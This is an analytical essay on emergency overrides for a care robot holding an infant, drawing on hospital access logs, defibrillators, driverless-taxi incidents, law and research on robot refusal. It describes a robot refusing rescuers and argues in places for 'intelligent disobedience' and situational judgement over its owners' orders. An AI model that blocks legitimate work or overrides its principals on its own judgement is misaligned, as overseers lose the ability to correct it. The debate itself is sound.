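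Review after the event is supposed to catch misuse of the exception, but hospitals struggle with the volume of records. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access-log records in one week, and proposes software that explains as many accesses as it can, so that people examine only the rest. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) uses a log from Amsterdam's Academic Medical Center to test a method that sorts users into groups, profiles each person's use of the override and measures how far that person departs from colleagues. Experts at the hospital found the profiles easy to understand and useful for investigating suspicious behaviour. The method helps them decide what to investigate but doesn't measure the rate of misuse, and it would presumably miss a bad habit that a whole department shared.

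A home robot would produce far less data. It might record one emergency in a year, and a parent could watch the whole recording that evening. But the parent may be the wrong reviewer. In McCarthy's story, the log of any rescue would have gone to Eliza Rambo, whose neglect made the rescue necessary. Someone outside the household also needs to have a duty to review the log. Swedish care providers have such a duty for patient records, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from IMY, the Swedish privacy authority.

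### Barriers that open when something breaks

An override helps only if someone can still use it when the power, the network or the robot has failed. A *fail-open* barrier lets people through when it loses power or contact, or cannot determine whether to admit them, whereas a *fail-closed* one, like AuthGuard-R, keeps them out.

Electrically locked fire exits normally fail open, meaning the lock releases when the alarm sounds or the power goes out, because trapping people in a burning building is worse than letting in a burglar. The choice is fairly easy because an exit door can let everyone out while staying locked from the outside. It is harder in maternity wards, where the lock is meant to stop someone leaving with a baby. Some wards put an ankle tag on each newborn and lock the exit when a tagged baby comes near it. These doors still have to open in a fire, so the hospital accepts that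 an abductor could set off the alarm to get out, and relies on staff to notice a stranger with a baby.

Implanted heart devices are the closest medical parallel to a care robot faced with a rescuer it doesn't recognise. If a woman with an implanted defibrillator collapses abroad, emergency staff who have never seen her may need to read the device or change its settings. She could die from the delay if it accepted commands only from her own clinic, but accepting commands from anyone would also let an attacker control it. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that they could alter a defibrillator's settings by radio. The same year, Tamara Denning, Kevin Fu and Tadayoshi Kohno proposed a device worn outside the body that makes the implant ignore unknown programming devices. Emergency staff can take it off the patient, and the implant then accepts their commands.

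Most implanted defibrillators already have a cruder override. A magnet held over the chest usually suspends the shocks until someone removes it. Anyone who can touch the patient can do this without identifying themselves, but this override gives the least control over the device, and they can't use it to reprogram the defibrillator.

Cars with electronic doors show the danger of not deciding in advance how a barrier should fail. In June 2024 in Scottsdale, Arizona, a grandmother strapped a 20-month-old girl into the back of a Tesla and closed the door. The car's low-voltage battery had died, so she could not reopen the car from outside, even though she was authorised to and had a working key. The girl was too young to use an inside release. Firefighters broke a window with an axe and got the girl out unhurt.

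There have been other such faults. In September 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from the 2021 model year, after parents complained that they could not reopen the doors to reach a child. Some parents had broken a window. US federal standards did not then require a mechanical release that worked from outside. China has since adopted a standard that requires mechanical releases inside and out on new car models from January 2027.

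As a last resort, the Scottsdale firefighters could take an axe to the car window with little risk to the child behind it. Force is riskier when a robot's arms are wrapped round the infant, and there the equivalent of the axe was Officer Oakes's marksmanship. A care robot therefore needs a mechanical release that works without power. If the arms fall open when the battery dies, the baby drops, and if they lock, nobody can get him out. The arms should keep supporting his weight until a person deliberately works the release. An abductor could use it too, but he would have to disable the robot first, and a robot without power could not have stopped him anyway.

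### Giving up less than the whole child

The main objection to borrowing hospitals' emergency-access rules for patient records is that a robot's mistake may be harder to undo. If a nosy clerk opens a record, the hospital can find out, dismiss the clerk and tell the patient, who has lost some privacy but still has the record. If a robot hands an infant to an impostor, the parents have lost their child, even if a perfect log shows exactly how it happened.

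Unlike a hospital, a robot therefore can't use review as its main protection. But it needn't refuse every rescuer, because a rescuer rarely needs full authority over the baby. Someone can clear a choking baby's airway without taking him out of the room. The rules can answer the objection by letting a person with little proof do limited things, such as clearing the airway, and requiring stronger proof for greater powers, such as taking the baby away.

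Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a wheelchair that separates powers in roughly this way. A remote helper can drive it over the internet, but the helper's commands have the lowest priority, and any movement of the occupant's joystick overrides them. The occupant or an attendant beside the chair can press a stop button, which takes priority over everything else but gives the attendant no way to steer. The chair's obstacle sensors may also stop it, but may never start or steer it.

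Anyone within reach can have access to the stop button because stopping the chair by mistake usually does little harm, while driving it by mistake can send it down a staircase. Chandra and colleagues built a scaled prototype and have not tested much of the safety logic they specify. Their emergency stop also depends on one small controller working correctly. The design is useful here for how it divides authority, but it provides little evidence yet about reliability.

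The table below is a made-up example that applies the idea to an infant. Nobody has built or tested it.

| What the person may do | What the robot asks for | What the robot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the baby | Nothing, if the robot has detected an emergency; otherwise the household's usual rule for visitors | Time, video and the sensor reading that triggered the exception |
| Examine him by touch | A stated reason that the robot's own readings don't contradict | The reason and each contact, with a message to the parents |
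| Treat him while the robot keeps hold | For first aid, readings that confirm the danger; for drugs or needles, professional identification as well | Each action, and his breathing and pulse before and after |
| Carry him with the robot following | A danger where he is, such as smoke, or a crew that matches the ambulance call the robot made | The person's face, the route and a live position sent to the parents and emergency services |
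| Take him away | Confirmed identity, and agreement from a responsible person who is not at the scene | Names, vehicle, destination and who agreed, with a same-day review by someone outside the household |

The first three permissions do not allow a handover, and the robot can withdraw them during use by stepping back or turning away. The fourth allows a supervised handover, and only the last lets the baby out of the robot's sight. If the log fails, the robot could still allow first aid, just as Tasali's team would let a clinician in without a log, but it should not let anyone take the baby away.

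In the case of the collapsed mother, her baby has stopped breathing. The courier, who once took a first-aid course, hears the robot calling for help. The robot lets him come close without asking for proof, because its own sensors have detected the emergency. It lays the baby on his back on the kitchen table and keeps a hand at the baby's side. The courier gives breaths and chest compressions while the ambulance service instructs him over the robot's speaker. "Keeps hold" cannot mean a tight grip here, because nobody can do compressions properly on a baby in a robot's arms.

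When the crew arrives, the robot can match them to the call it made and let them carry the baby to the ambulance. The courier neither had nor needed permission to carry the baby anywhere. The strict rule would have kept him out altogether, while a rule allowing "anyone" to take the baby would have let him leave with the child before the ambulance came.

The same scheme would have improved the scene in McCarthy's story by distinguishing people who wanted to help Travis from those who wanted to remove him. A doctor could have felt his cold limbs and, after showing identification, started a drip while R781 held him. Captain Farrel would still have needed someone else's agreement to take the boy away, and Travis would have stayed with the robot that was keeping him alive.

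Grading protects a baby much better from abduction than from assault, because an attacker only has to get within reach. The robot may be able to pull away from a blow, but not always in time. Someone could also fake or cause an emergency, by lighting paper under the smoke detector or by covering the baby's mouth. A false alarm should therefore gain that person as little as possible, and the robot should treat an emergency that began when a stranger arrived differently from one it had already detected. How sure the robot must be before it lets go depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. However carefully parents write the five rows, some emergency will fit none of them, which is the main argument for letting the robot judge.

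The fourth permission may also turn into the fifth without anyone deciding to change it. A neighbour might carry the baby down a smoky staircase while the wheeled robot stops at the top, or an ambulance crew might have no room for the robot and no time to discuss it. The designer has to settle in advance whether "with the robot following" is a condition or a preference. Treating it as a condition would leave the baby in the smoke, but treating it as a preference would let anyone leave the robot behind by taking the stairs.

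## The case for asking a human with authority

When an emergency fits none of the written exceptions, someone may still be able to decide over the phone what the robot should do. *Referral* means that the robot passes the decision to a human who has the authority to make it. On this view, a robot facing a rescuer it has no permission to admit should keep the baby safe, find a person entitled to decide, and carry out the decision. It should not send the rescuer away for good or decide for itself whether to admit her.

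A nursery worker who phones a mother about an unknown aunt is referring the decision to someone with authority. R781 never does this, and its standoff with the police eases only when Captain Farrel asks it what can be done.

### A referral, step by step

Suppose a five-month-old has a high fever while his parents are at a wedding. A neighbour who is a doctor hears him crying, comes over and wants to drive him to hospital, but she isn't on the list of people authorised to take him. He is breathing normally, so an exception for babies who have stopped breathing would not cover him. Under the graded permissions sketched earlier, she may examine him but not leave with him.

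The robot first takes the baby away from the open door, checks his breathing and temperature, and settles him somewhere comfortable. The designer has to decide whether the robot should hold him or put him in a cot. He is harder to snatch from the robot's arms, but a struggle there could hurt him.

The robot then explains its refusal in a way the doctor can act on, telling her that she has no permission to take the infant, that his parents can give it, and that it is phoning them now. Referring the request to a parent also avoids R781's deadlock over privacy, because the robot can phone the mother itself and put her on speaker without telling anyone where she is.

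If neither parent answers, the robot tries a substitute whom they have named, such as an aunt. The parents must have given her the power to decide who may take the baby. Permission to collect the baby isn't enough, since a grandfather might have that for Tuesday afternoons without any say over who else may take the child. If the aunt doesn't answer either, the robot calls an emergency service, which can give advice, send an ambulance or send police officers with legal powers of their own.

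Each step needs a time limit, and the limit should depend on the baby's condition. The times below are invented to show the idea.

| Whom the robot calls | Baby well | Baby ill but breathing normally | Baby not breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Waits 5 minutes | Waits 60 seconds | Tells them, doesn't wait |
| Named substitute | Waits 5 minutes | Waits 60 seconds | Tells her, doesn't wait |
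| Emergency service | Calls if the visitor won't leave | Calls when the substitute's time runs out | Calls at once, before anyone else |

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog with a timer of this sort, built for older people who live alone. When the system detects signs of trouble, the dog asks "Are you okay?" and raises the alarm unless the person confirms in time. The software adds up weighted signs: 0.55 for a fall, 0.50 for words of distress, 0.35 for prolonged lying and 0.25 for closed eyes. A total of 0.5 gives the person 60 seconds to answer, 0.7 gives 40 seconds and 0.9 gives 20. Lying down or closed eyes alone also start a 60-second check. A new sign at time *t* can shorten the wait but never lengthen it, because the system uses the earlier of the existing deadline and *t* plus the new waiting time. In staged trials, the alarm went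 off after 60 seconds for a fall alone and after about 27 seconds for a fall followed by lying down.

Those signs would be useless for an infant, who spends much of the day lying down with his eyes closed and can't say that he is okay. The evidence is also thin, because one researcher acted out all 25 physical trials and nobody measured whether the alerts reached anyone. The timing rule still carries over. If the feverish baby gets worse, the robot should switch to shorter limits, and a brief improvement shouldn't restore the longer ones. Anyone can tell the dog to stop moving without cancelling its alerts, and a visitor should likewise be able to halt a care robot without silencing its calls for help.

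Sometimes nobody will answer, so the designer has to choose a default in advance, and it should again depend on the baby's condition. While he is stable, he stays where he is, the doctor may stay with him, and the robot keeps calling. If his readings cross a danger limit that the parents accepted beforehand, the robot lets the doctor take him to hospital and goes with them. If the robot treated silence as permission, an impostor could get the baby by coming while the parents are on a plane. If it treated silence as a lasting refusal, it could block a rescue indefinitely because the father has had a stroke and can't answer.

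Getting an answer can be a problem too. If R781 had phoned Eliza Rambo, she might have told it not to call the police and never to ring her again. A procedure that accepts the first answer would have left the decision to the person who was neglecting Travis. So when the robot's own readings show that the baby is in danger, no parent should be able to stop it from contacting an emergency service.

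### Reasons from the machine, authority from the human

Briggs and Scheutz had already proposed checks for a robot to run before accepting an order. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after a robot refuses, in a short position paper titled *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They did not build or test a robot. They argue that a machine that refuses must justify its refusal, and that people must be able to overrule it in at least some situations.

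They want two channels between machine and human. The machine uses one to explain why it refused and why it could not have decided otherwise, for instance by supplying a safety analysis if it refused on safety grounds. The human uses the other to prove that she has the authority to override the refusal and to accept liability for what follows. In one of their examples, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn.

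Whether the user may override a refusal depends on the machine's reason for refusing. The first two columns below give their scheme, and this report adds the examples with an infant.

| Ground for refusing | May the user override? | Example with an infant |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The robot's arm has jammed and it can't lift him |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | His mother, just home from surgery, wants to hold him against her doctor's advice |
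| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No | His father orders the robot to hand him to a drunken friend |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | His mother orders it to carry him out through heat that will ruin its motors |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | His father orders it to wheel him through a park that bans robots |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | The robot is sterilising bottles when his mother wants his medicine |

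Slavkovik and colleagues are not quite consistent about danger to the user. Early in the paper they treat it, like danger to others, as something no human should be able to command. Later they conclude that people may accept risks to themselves. This hardly matters for an infant, who isn't giving the orders. He is a bystander, like the workers near an industrial robot, who can't consent to a risk that the operator takes with their safety. The father therefore can't override the robot's refusal to hand his son to a drunken friend, however much liability he accepts, which seems right.

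The scheme works less well for a paramedic whom nobody has listed. Handing her the baby would be safe, so neither safety ground explains the refusal. The robot refuses because the household's rule forbids the handover, and the closest ground in the scheme is breaking a norm. A user may override that refusal, but the paramedic isn't a user, and she lacks the proof of authority that the second channel requires. The procedure is also slow. To override a refusal based on safety or efficiency, a human need only show authority and accept liability. For a refusal based on norms, Slavkovik and colleagues propose a structured dialogue with conditions for when it ends, and an ambulance crew would have to go through it during the emergency.

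A mistaken safety refusal could be worse. Suppose the robot wrongly concludes that moving the baby would injure his neck, and refuses to let the crew lift him out of a smoky room. Under the scheme, nobody may override the refusal, because the danger is to a third party, the baby. The scheme takes into account the harm that obeying might do to him but not the harm of refusing, even though he can't consent to either.

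To fix both problems, someone with legal power to protect the child must be able to overrule the robot's refusal, even if she is not its user. The robot could still give her its reasons, since she might not know about the neck, but she makes the decision after hearing them.

Asking a stranger to accept liability also does little to protect an infant. A passenger who accepts liability for an illegal U-turn takes on the likely cost, a fine, but a stranger who accepts liability for a baby settles only who pays if something happens to the baby. An abductor would agree to it anyway. The demand may also do harm, because an honest neighbour could hesitate to take legal responsibility for a sick child. It would be better to settle in advance that an ambulance crew acts under its employer's liability, so that nobody has to discuss it at the door.

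### Who can overrule a parent

The law already allows some people to overrule a parent, and it gives them different powers. In England and Wales, section 46 of the Children Act 1989 lets a police officer remove an endangered child without a court order. Police protection lasts at most 72 hours, and the police must tell the parents and the local authority as soon as they reasonably can. The police do not gain parental responsibility. Section 46 does not let an officer enter the house, although a separate power allows entry to save life or limb. A robot that answers the door may therefore have to consider separately whether the officer may come in and whether the officer may take the baby.

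California has a comparable rule in section 305 of its Welfare and Institutions Code. A police officer may take a child into temporary custody without a warrant if there is reasonable cause to think that the child falls under the state's child protection law and either needs immediate medical care or is in immediate danger of abuse. The rule also covers a sick or injured child in need of care whom the officer finds in a street or other public place. Travis, cold and acidotic on a city pavement, would fit that description well. If Farrel had been a California officer, he would probably not have needed Eliza Rambo's permission, and R781's rule would have stopped him from doing something the law allowed.

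Section 305 also covers a child left unattended in a way that immediately threatens his health or safety. The officer must first try to reach a parent and, if that fails, notify a county social worker. This is close to the referral procedure above, with the officer making the calls. But it is unclear whether a baby alone with a robot is unattended. English law allows a person who has care of a child without parental responsibility, such as a babysitter, to do what is reasonable to safeguard him, but this doesn't extend to a robot because a robot is not a person.

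Doctors and paramedics have a narrower power than the police. In England and the United States, they may treat a child without a parent's consent when the child needs urgent treatment and there is no time to get consent. Ambulance crews can normally also take the child to hospital. Most such cases involve an absent or unconscious parent, but the Texas Supreme Court went further in *Miller v. HCA* (2003). The parents of an extremely premature baby had told the hospital not to resuscitate her, but a doctor resuscitated her at birth. She survived with severe disabilities, the outcome her parents had wanted to avoid. The court held that the doctor had not needed consent, because he could not assess her until she was born, and by then there was no time to get consent or a court order. The decision binds only Texas courts.

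A police officer can therefore take a child when a paramedic can only treat him, so a robot should ask what a rescuer wants to do before it asks whose approval is needed. The neighbour with the car has neither the officer's power nor the paramedic's. She may later plead necessity as a defence, but she can't show the robot a statute that entitles her to take the baby.

Owning the robot gives nobody a right to block a rescue either. The closest case is *Ploof v. Putnam*, which Vermont's Supreme Court decided in 1908. Ploof was sailing a sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm struck. He tied up at the dock of a private island, but the owner's servant cast the boat off. The storm wrecked it and threw the family into the water, injuring them. The court held that necessity justified using the dock without permission, and that the owner could be liable for what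 his servant had done. The court was ruling on whether the claim could go ahead, so it took Ploof's account as true.

A robot that refuses a rescuer on its owner's orders resembles that servant, although a court today might treat it as a defective product and hold the manufacturer liable instead. The case gives owners and manufacturers a reason to include a way to override the refusal. It doesn't help the rescuer at the time, just as Ploof could not stop the servant from untying the rope. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), Minnesota's Supreme Court made a shipowner pay for the damage his vessel did to a dock while sheltering there. Someone who breaks a robot's arm to free a baby might likewise owe its owner for the arm. Slavkovik and colleagues ask who has the right to damage the machine, and these cases suggest that a rescuer may damage it first and settle any compensation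 afterwards.

### Driverless taxis and emergency crews

No household robot has a tested referral system for rescuers, but driverless taxis have something close to one. A taxi that blocks an ambulance is only an analogy for a robot that holds on to an infant, though rescuers face the same practical difficulty in both cases. They have lawful authority, but the machine beside them isn't doing what they need, and the human who controls it is somewhere else.

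San Francisco learned this in 2023, when Waymo and Cruise were expanding their driverless car services there. In January a Cruise car drove towards the hoses at a fire, and firefighters stopped it by smashing its front window. By August the Fire Department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. That month it also reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass. The department's count records its crews' complaints and doesn't show how many of the cases harmed anyone.

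California passed a law known as AB 1777, which Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) described as a direct response to San Francisco's experience. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, in force since 1 July 2026, a firefighter blocked by a driverless car can phone an emergency line that the company must staff whenever its cars are on public roads, and a human must pick up within 30 seconds. She can also reach a human within 30 seconds through a voice link on the car. That human must be able to immobilise the car, move it as she directs or let her move it. If the car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The override clause doesn't mention ambulance crews, though they can use the phone and voice links.

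Officials can also order every driverless car out of an area. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state vehicle department's April announcement of its new rules, adds that companies must annually update their plans for dealing with first responders. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that those plans must include instructions for crews on how to remove a car from the road.

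The department's rules also cover lost connections, the weak point of any referral to a human. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to monitor the link to each driverless car over a redundant network. Companies must describe what the car does if the link fails, and what their staff do when the car puts itself into a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere fairly safe. Such a condition is harder to define for a care robot. An empty taxi can safely stand still for an hour, but a baby held by a stopped robot will need feeding. Even a stopped taxi may put others at risk if it blocks an ambulance.

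That happened in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, where California's law does not apply. A Waymo on its way to a passenger stopped across the street as an ambulance tried to reach a mass shooting. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes an officer who apparently spoke to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it away. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* instead says the company moved the car at his request, and quotes the waiting passenger's estimate that it blocked emergency vehicles for "a couple of minutes". Waymo told CBS that the car had begun a U-turn at once and that the officer assisted. The head of the local ambulance service said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient.

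So the referral worked, but the officer on the spot knew what to do and could drive the car himself, whereas a household robot's neighbours have had no training. California's 30-second period also starts only when an official makes contact. A care robot can start the call itself as soon as it refuses, so the rescuer doesn't have to look for a number.

Other incidents suggest that the cars too often fail to recognise that they need help. In July, a week after California's law took effect, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, smoke and fire. In its letter to the companies, NHTSA rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and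 it calls the failure a "functional insufficiency". AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo got into a standoff with a fire engine at an Austin hotel in September and, according to the headline, a human supervisor had to intervene. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a video of another Waymo, in San Francisco, trying to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

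A human with authority is little help if the robot fails to detect that a call is needed. This is less of a problem for a robot that refuses everyone it doesn't know, because each refusal can trigger a call automatically. The greater concern is a baby whose condition worsens without obvious signs when no visitor is there, since there is no refusal to trigger a call.

### Whom people want a robot to obey

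Care workers seem to find ranked authority natural. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) studied seven caregivers at a home for older people in the American Midwest, of whom five were observed at work and five were interviewed, with three doing both. All but one of those interviewed wanted a hierarchy of authority over who could command a care robot. One thought a nurse manager should set the robot's priorities, with caregivers able to interrupt as needs came up. Another recalled a resident who had asked for somebody to kill her, and pointed out that a robot must not do everything a resident tells it to.

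The sample was tiny and came from a single facility, and those interviewed knew robots only from films and other media. Their patients were also adults who could speak for themselves. Still, in the hierarchy they described, a nurse manager or a colleague covering for her is at work, so somebody with authority is available even at three in the morning. Households lack this cover, so parents who want a robot to refer decisions to a human have to provide it by naming substitutes who will answer the phone.

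Members of the public tend to base authority on ownership instead. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports an Open Roboethics Initiative poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese stroke patient who wants junk food. More than three quarters of the 325 responses favoured the robot obeying the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

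Robohub doesn't describe how the pollsters found their respondents, so the percentages may not represent anyone else. The question was also easier than the one about an infant, because Emma is risking her own health, and people who think she may do so are defending her right to run her own life. A father who owns a robot and tells it to keep a paramedic away from his son is risking his son's health. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, Emma could override the robot's refusal, but the father could not if his order endangered his son. Ownership is a poor guide to who should decide about the child, though it can reasonably settle who decides about household chores.

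One respondent proposed that the robot should refuse once or twice, with some "caring rhetoric", and then obey. That may be a decent compromise for Emma's gin, but it would be disastrous for an infant, because the robot would hand the child to anyone who kept asking.

### What the calls cost in time

Referral takes time that a baby may not have. Brain damage can begin after roughly four minutes without oxygen. In the middle column of the invented timetable above, the robot waits 60 seconds for the parents and 60 for the aunt. If the emergency service then takes 30 seconds to answer, which is the limit California sets for taxi companies, two and a half minutes pass before anybody with authority hears what is wrong. The person who answers still has to understand the situation and decide, perhaps after hearing conflicting accounts from the robot and the rescuer.

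The robot can cut much of this delay by making all the calls at once. It may then get conflicting answers, so it needs an order of precedence. A parent's answer should outrank the aunt's, and an official acting within her legal powers should outrank both. The robot can also send its readings and a few seconds of video with each call, so the mother doesn't have to work out what has happened from a noisy conversation.

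The better reply is that most life-saving help needn't wait for the calls. A courier can clear a choking baby's airway under an exception written in advance, while the robot is still dialling. The person it reaches then only has to decide whether the baby may leave, and with whom, which usually takes longer to become urgent. The feverish baby can wait two and a half minutes for a decision about the doctor's car. He couldn't wait if the house were on fire, but the parents can foresee fires and write an exception for them too. Referral therefore works as a supplement to written exceptions, but babies would die if it replaced them.

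Asking a human also requires enough humans to answer. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation to the company's staff that replies fell behind and some cars held up traffic. Household robots would have the same problem in an earthquake or a flood, when thousands of them might call within a few minutes, with parents stranded and the emergency lines already full. More staff would help with smaller surges, but no company is likely to employ enough for a major disaster, when strangers are most likely to be rescuing children from houses.

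The hardest case is one in which the baby gets worse slowly. Suppose the doctor is still in the kitchen after half an hour, and the phones are dead, so nobody with authority can be reached. The baby's fever has risen but hasn't crossed any limit his parents set. He has become limp and uninterested in his bottle, which worries the doctor more than his temperature does, but no exception covers these symptoms. The robot can keep holding him because nobody with authority has told it to hand him over, or it can consider whether the doctor is right.

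## The case for letting the robot judge

The doctor in the kitchen has noticed symptoms that the parents' exceptions don't mention, and the robot can't reach anyone with authority. *Situational judgement* means the robot decides from the circumstances whether following the rule serves the rule's purpose. The parents' rule exists to keep the baby from harm, so the robot would consider whether he is safer in its arms or in the doctor's car, and hand him over if the car is safer.

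Supporters can hold this view without believing that robots are wise, because their main argument is that parents and designers can't list every exception. The remaining cases still have to be decided, and a robot that always refuses in those cases is deciding them without considering the baby's condition.

### Why nobody can finish the list

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in a 1957 lecture at Harvard. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the *core* of the rule and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*.

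In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why better drafting would not get rid of the doubtful cases. Legislators must leave some choices for later, he wrote, "because we are men, not gods". They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully settled what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the loss of cars, but if nobody thought of electric toy cars, it hasn't decided whether quiet is also worth disappointing a child who has one.

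The rule "No unauthorised person may touch the infant" also has unclear cases. A stranger who lifts the baby out of his cot is touching him, but it is less clear whether a neighbour touches him by pulling a blanket off his face, or whether a surgeon does by operating a robotic arm from another city. The parents also haven't fully decided what they want from the rule. They accept that keeping strangers away is worth some annoyance to relatives. But most parents would hate to be asked how much risk of abduction they would accept to get a limp baby to hospital twenty minutes sooner, and these parents haven't decided.

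Hart still thought a fixed rule works well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. His example is killing, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. Where circumstances vary too much, the law sets a standard such as reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether someone met it.

Handing a baby to a stranger is more like killing, because it is nearly always wrong and most of the exceptions are easy to name. Deciding whether a sick baby needs a hospital is more like taking reasonable care. Hart's account therefore supports written rules for most of a care robot's encounters and judgement for the rest. But by judgement he meant an "informed, official choice" made by people whom a higher court can correct. A household robot holds no office, and a correction may come too late to help the baby.

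Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he denied that anyone could apply even the core of a rule without thinking about its purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but this one would not make noise or run anyone over.

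Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but is still awake. Fuller suggested that a judge could be faithful to the law while freeing the sleeper and fining the man who was awake.

In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) considers the station a better example than the truck, because someone could argue that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger is certainly asleep. Schauer also thinks Fuller misunderstood his own truck example. The truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" already covers trucks, whatever the rule is for. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have mentioned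 the rule. His other cases include one from the 17th-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in which a surgeon breaks a law against drawing blood in the street by performing an emergency operation there.

An unlisted paramedic is in the same position as the surgeon. She wants to touch the baby without permission, so a clearer definition of "touch" would not help her. The robot can let her touch the baby only if it follows the rule's purpose rather than its wording.

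A robot that interprets its rule by its purpose would sometimes refuse people who have permission, just as Fuller's judge fines a man who had not broken the letter of the law. In McCarthy's story, Eliza Rambo had every right to hold Travis, but given the rule's purpose, she should not have been holding him. A father who is pleased that the robot makes exceptions for paramedics may be furious when it refuses to hand him his child.

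McCarthy had met the same difficulty in artificial intelligence long before he wrote about R781. In the late 1970s he named it the *qualification problem*. Nobody can state all the conditions under which a general rule about the world holds. A rowing boat will take someone across a river if it has oars, the oars fit the rowlocks, the boat doesn't leak, and so on without end. He proposed letting a program assume that nothing is wrong with the boat unless the program has information that something is.

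The rule "Only people with the mother's permission may touch the infant" has unstated conditions too. It holds if she is conscious, nobody is threatening her, and she isn't the one harming the infant. The parents could add ten more conditions and still miss the one that matters. Under McCarthy's remedy, the robot would follow the rule by default and drop it if it learned of something abnormal, but it would still have to know what counts as abnormal. Smoke is easy to classify, but a limp baby is much harder because healthy babies go limp when they sleep.

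### Guide dogs and the five steps

A robot that consulted the purpose of its rule every time would have no rule, as Schauer argued about a waiter who admits well-behaved dogs despite a no-dogs rule. Designers therefore usually let the robot depart from an order only when it detects a conflict. *Intelligent disobedience* means refusing or departing from an order because following it would cause harm. The term comes from guide dogs, which are trained to stay put when a blind handler tells them to cross in front of a car.

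In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that robots that work with people need to be able to disobey orders, and uses a five-step model that Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed earlier. The robot has standing goals, such as keeping its handler safe. It works out what the person currently wants, then how the person plans to get it, and checks whether that plan is consistent with its goals. If not, it mediates, which can mean suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order.

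Inferring the person's plan lets the robot do more than check whether an order is safe. Mirsky imagines a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot can propose a different route at once, so the handler still reaches the destination.

The same steps would have helped R781 on the street. Its standing goal would be to keep Travis alive. Captain Farrel means well, but he wants to take the baby and presumably pass him to Child Welfare, where nobody would rock him for hours. That conflicts with the robot's goal. Mediation would mean offering Farrel a plan that meets both aims, such as a warm room where the police can watch while the robot keeps caring for Travis. R781 proposed something like this only when Farrel asked. *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that the wording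 of a refusal matters too, and "I'm not allowed" didn't tell the captain what the robot would accept.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to Mohammed, a care-home resident with depression and trouble breathing. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke, refuses, and suggests meditation or a talk with a nurse. It would simply tell a healthy visitor that smoking is forbidden there.

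Paster and colleagues wrote this proposal for a competition and had not tested it. They acknowledge its weaknesses, including that Mohammed may simply want his phone. The model also leaves designers to decide when the robot should disobey, assumes that robot and user want the same things, and gives no guidance for several users whose aims conflict. An infant's case almost always involves such a conflict, because he can't give orders and the adults who give them may disagree about what he needs.

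Guide dogs also make the idea look safer than it is. A dog that disobeys usually stops or steers away from a hazard to protect the person who gave the order, whereas a robot that hands over a baby against his parents' orders takes a drastic step on behalf of somebody else. Mirsky does extend the idea that far, on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A dog's refusal to cross is level 2, and pulling its handler away from an obstacle is level 3. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, or a driverless car might exceed the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical crisis. The warehouse robot is closer to a care robot that breaks its access rule, but it is hypothetical, while people have relied on guide dogs for generations.

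### The captain's demand, check by check

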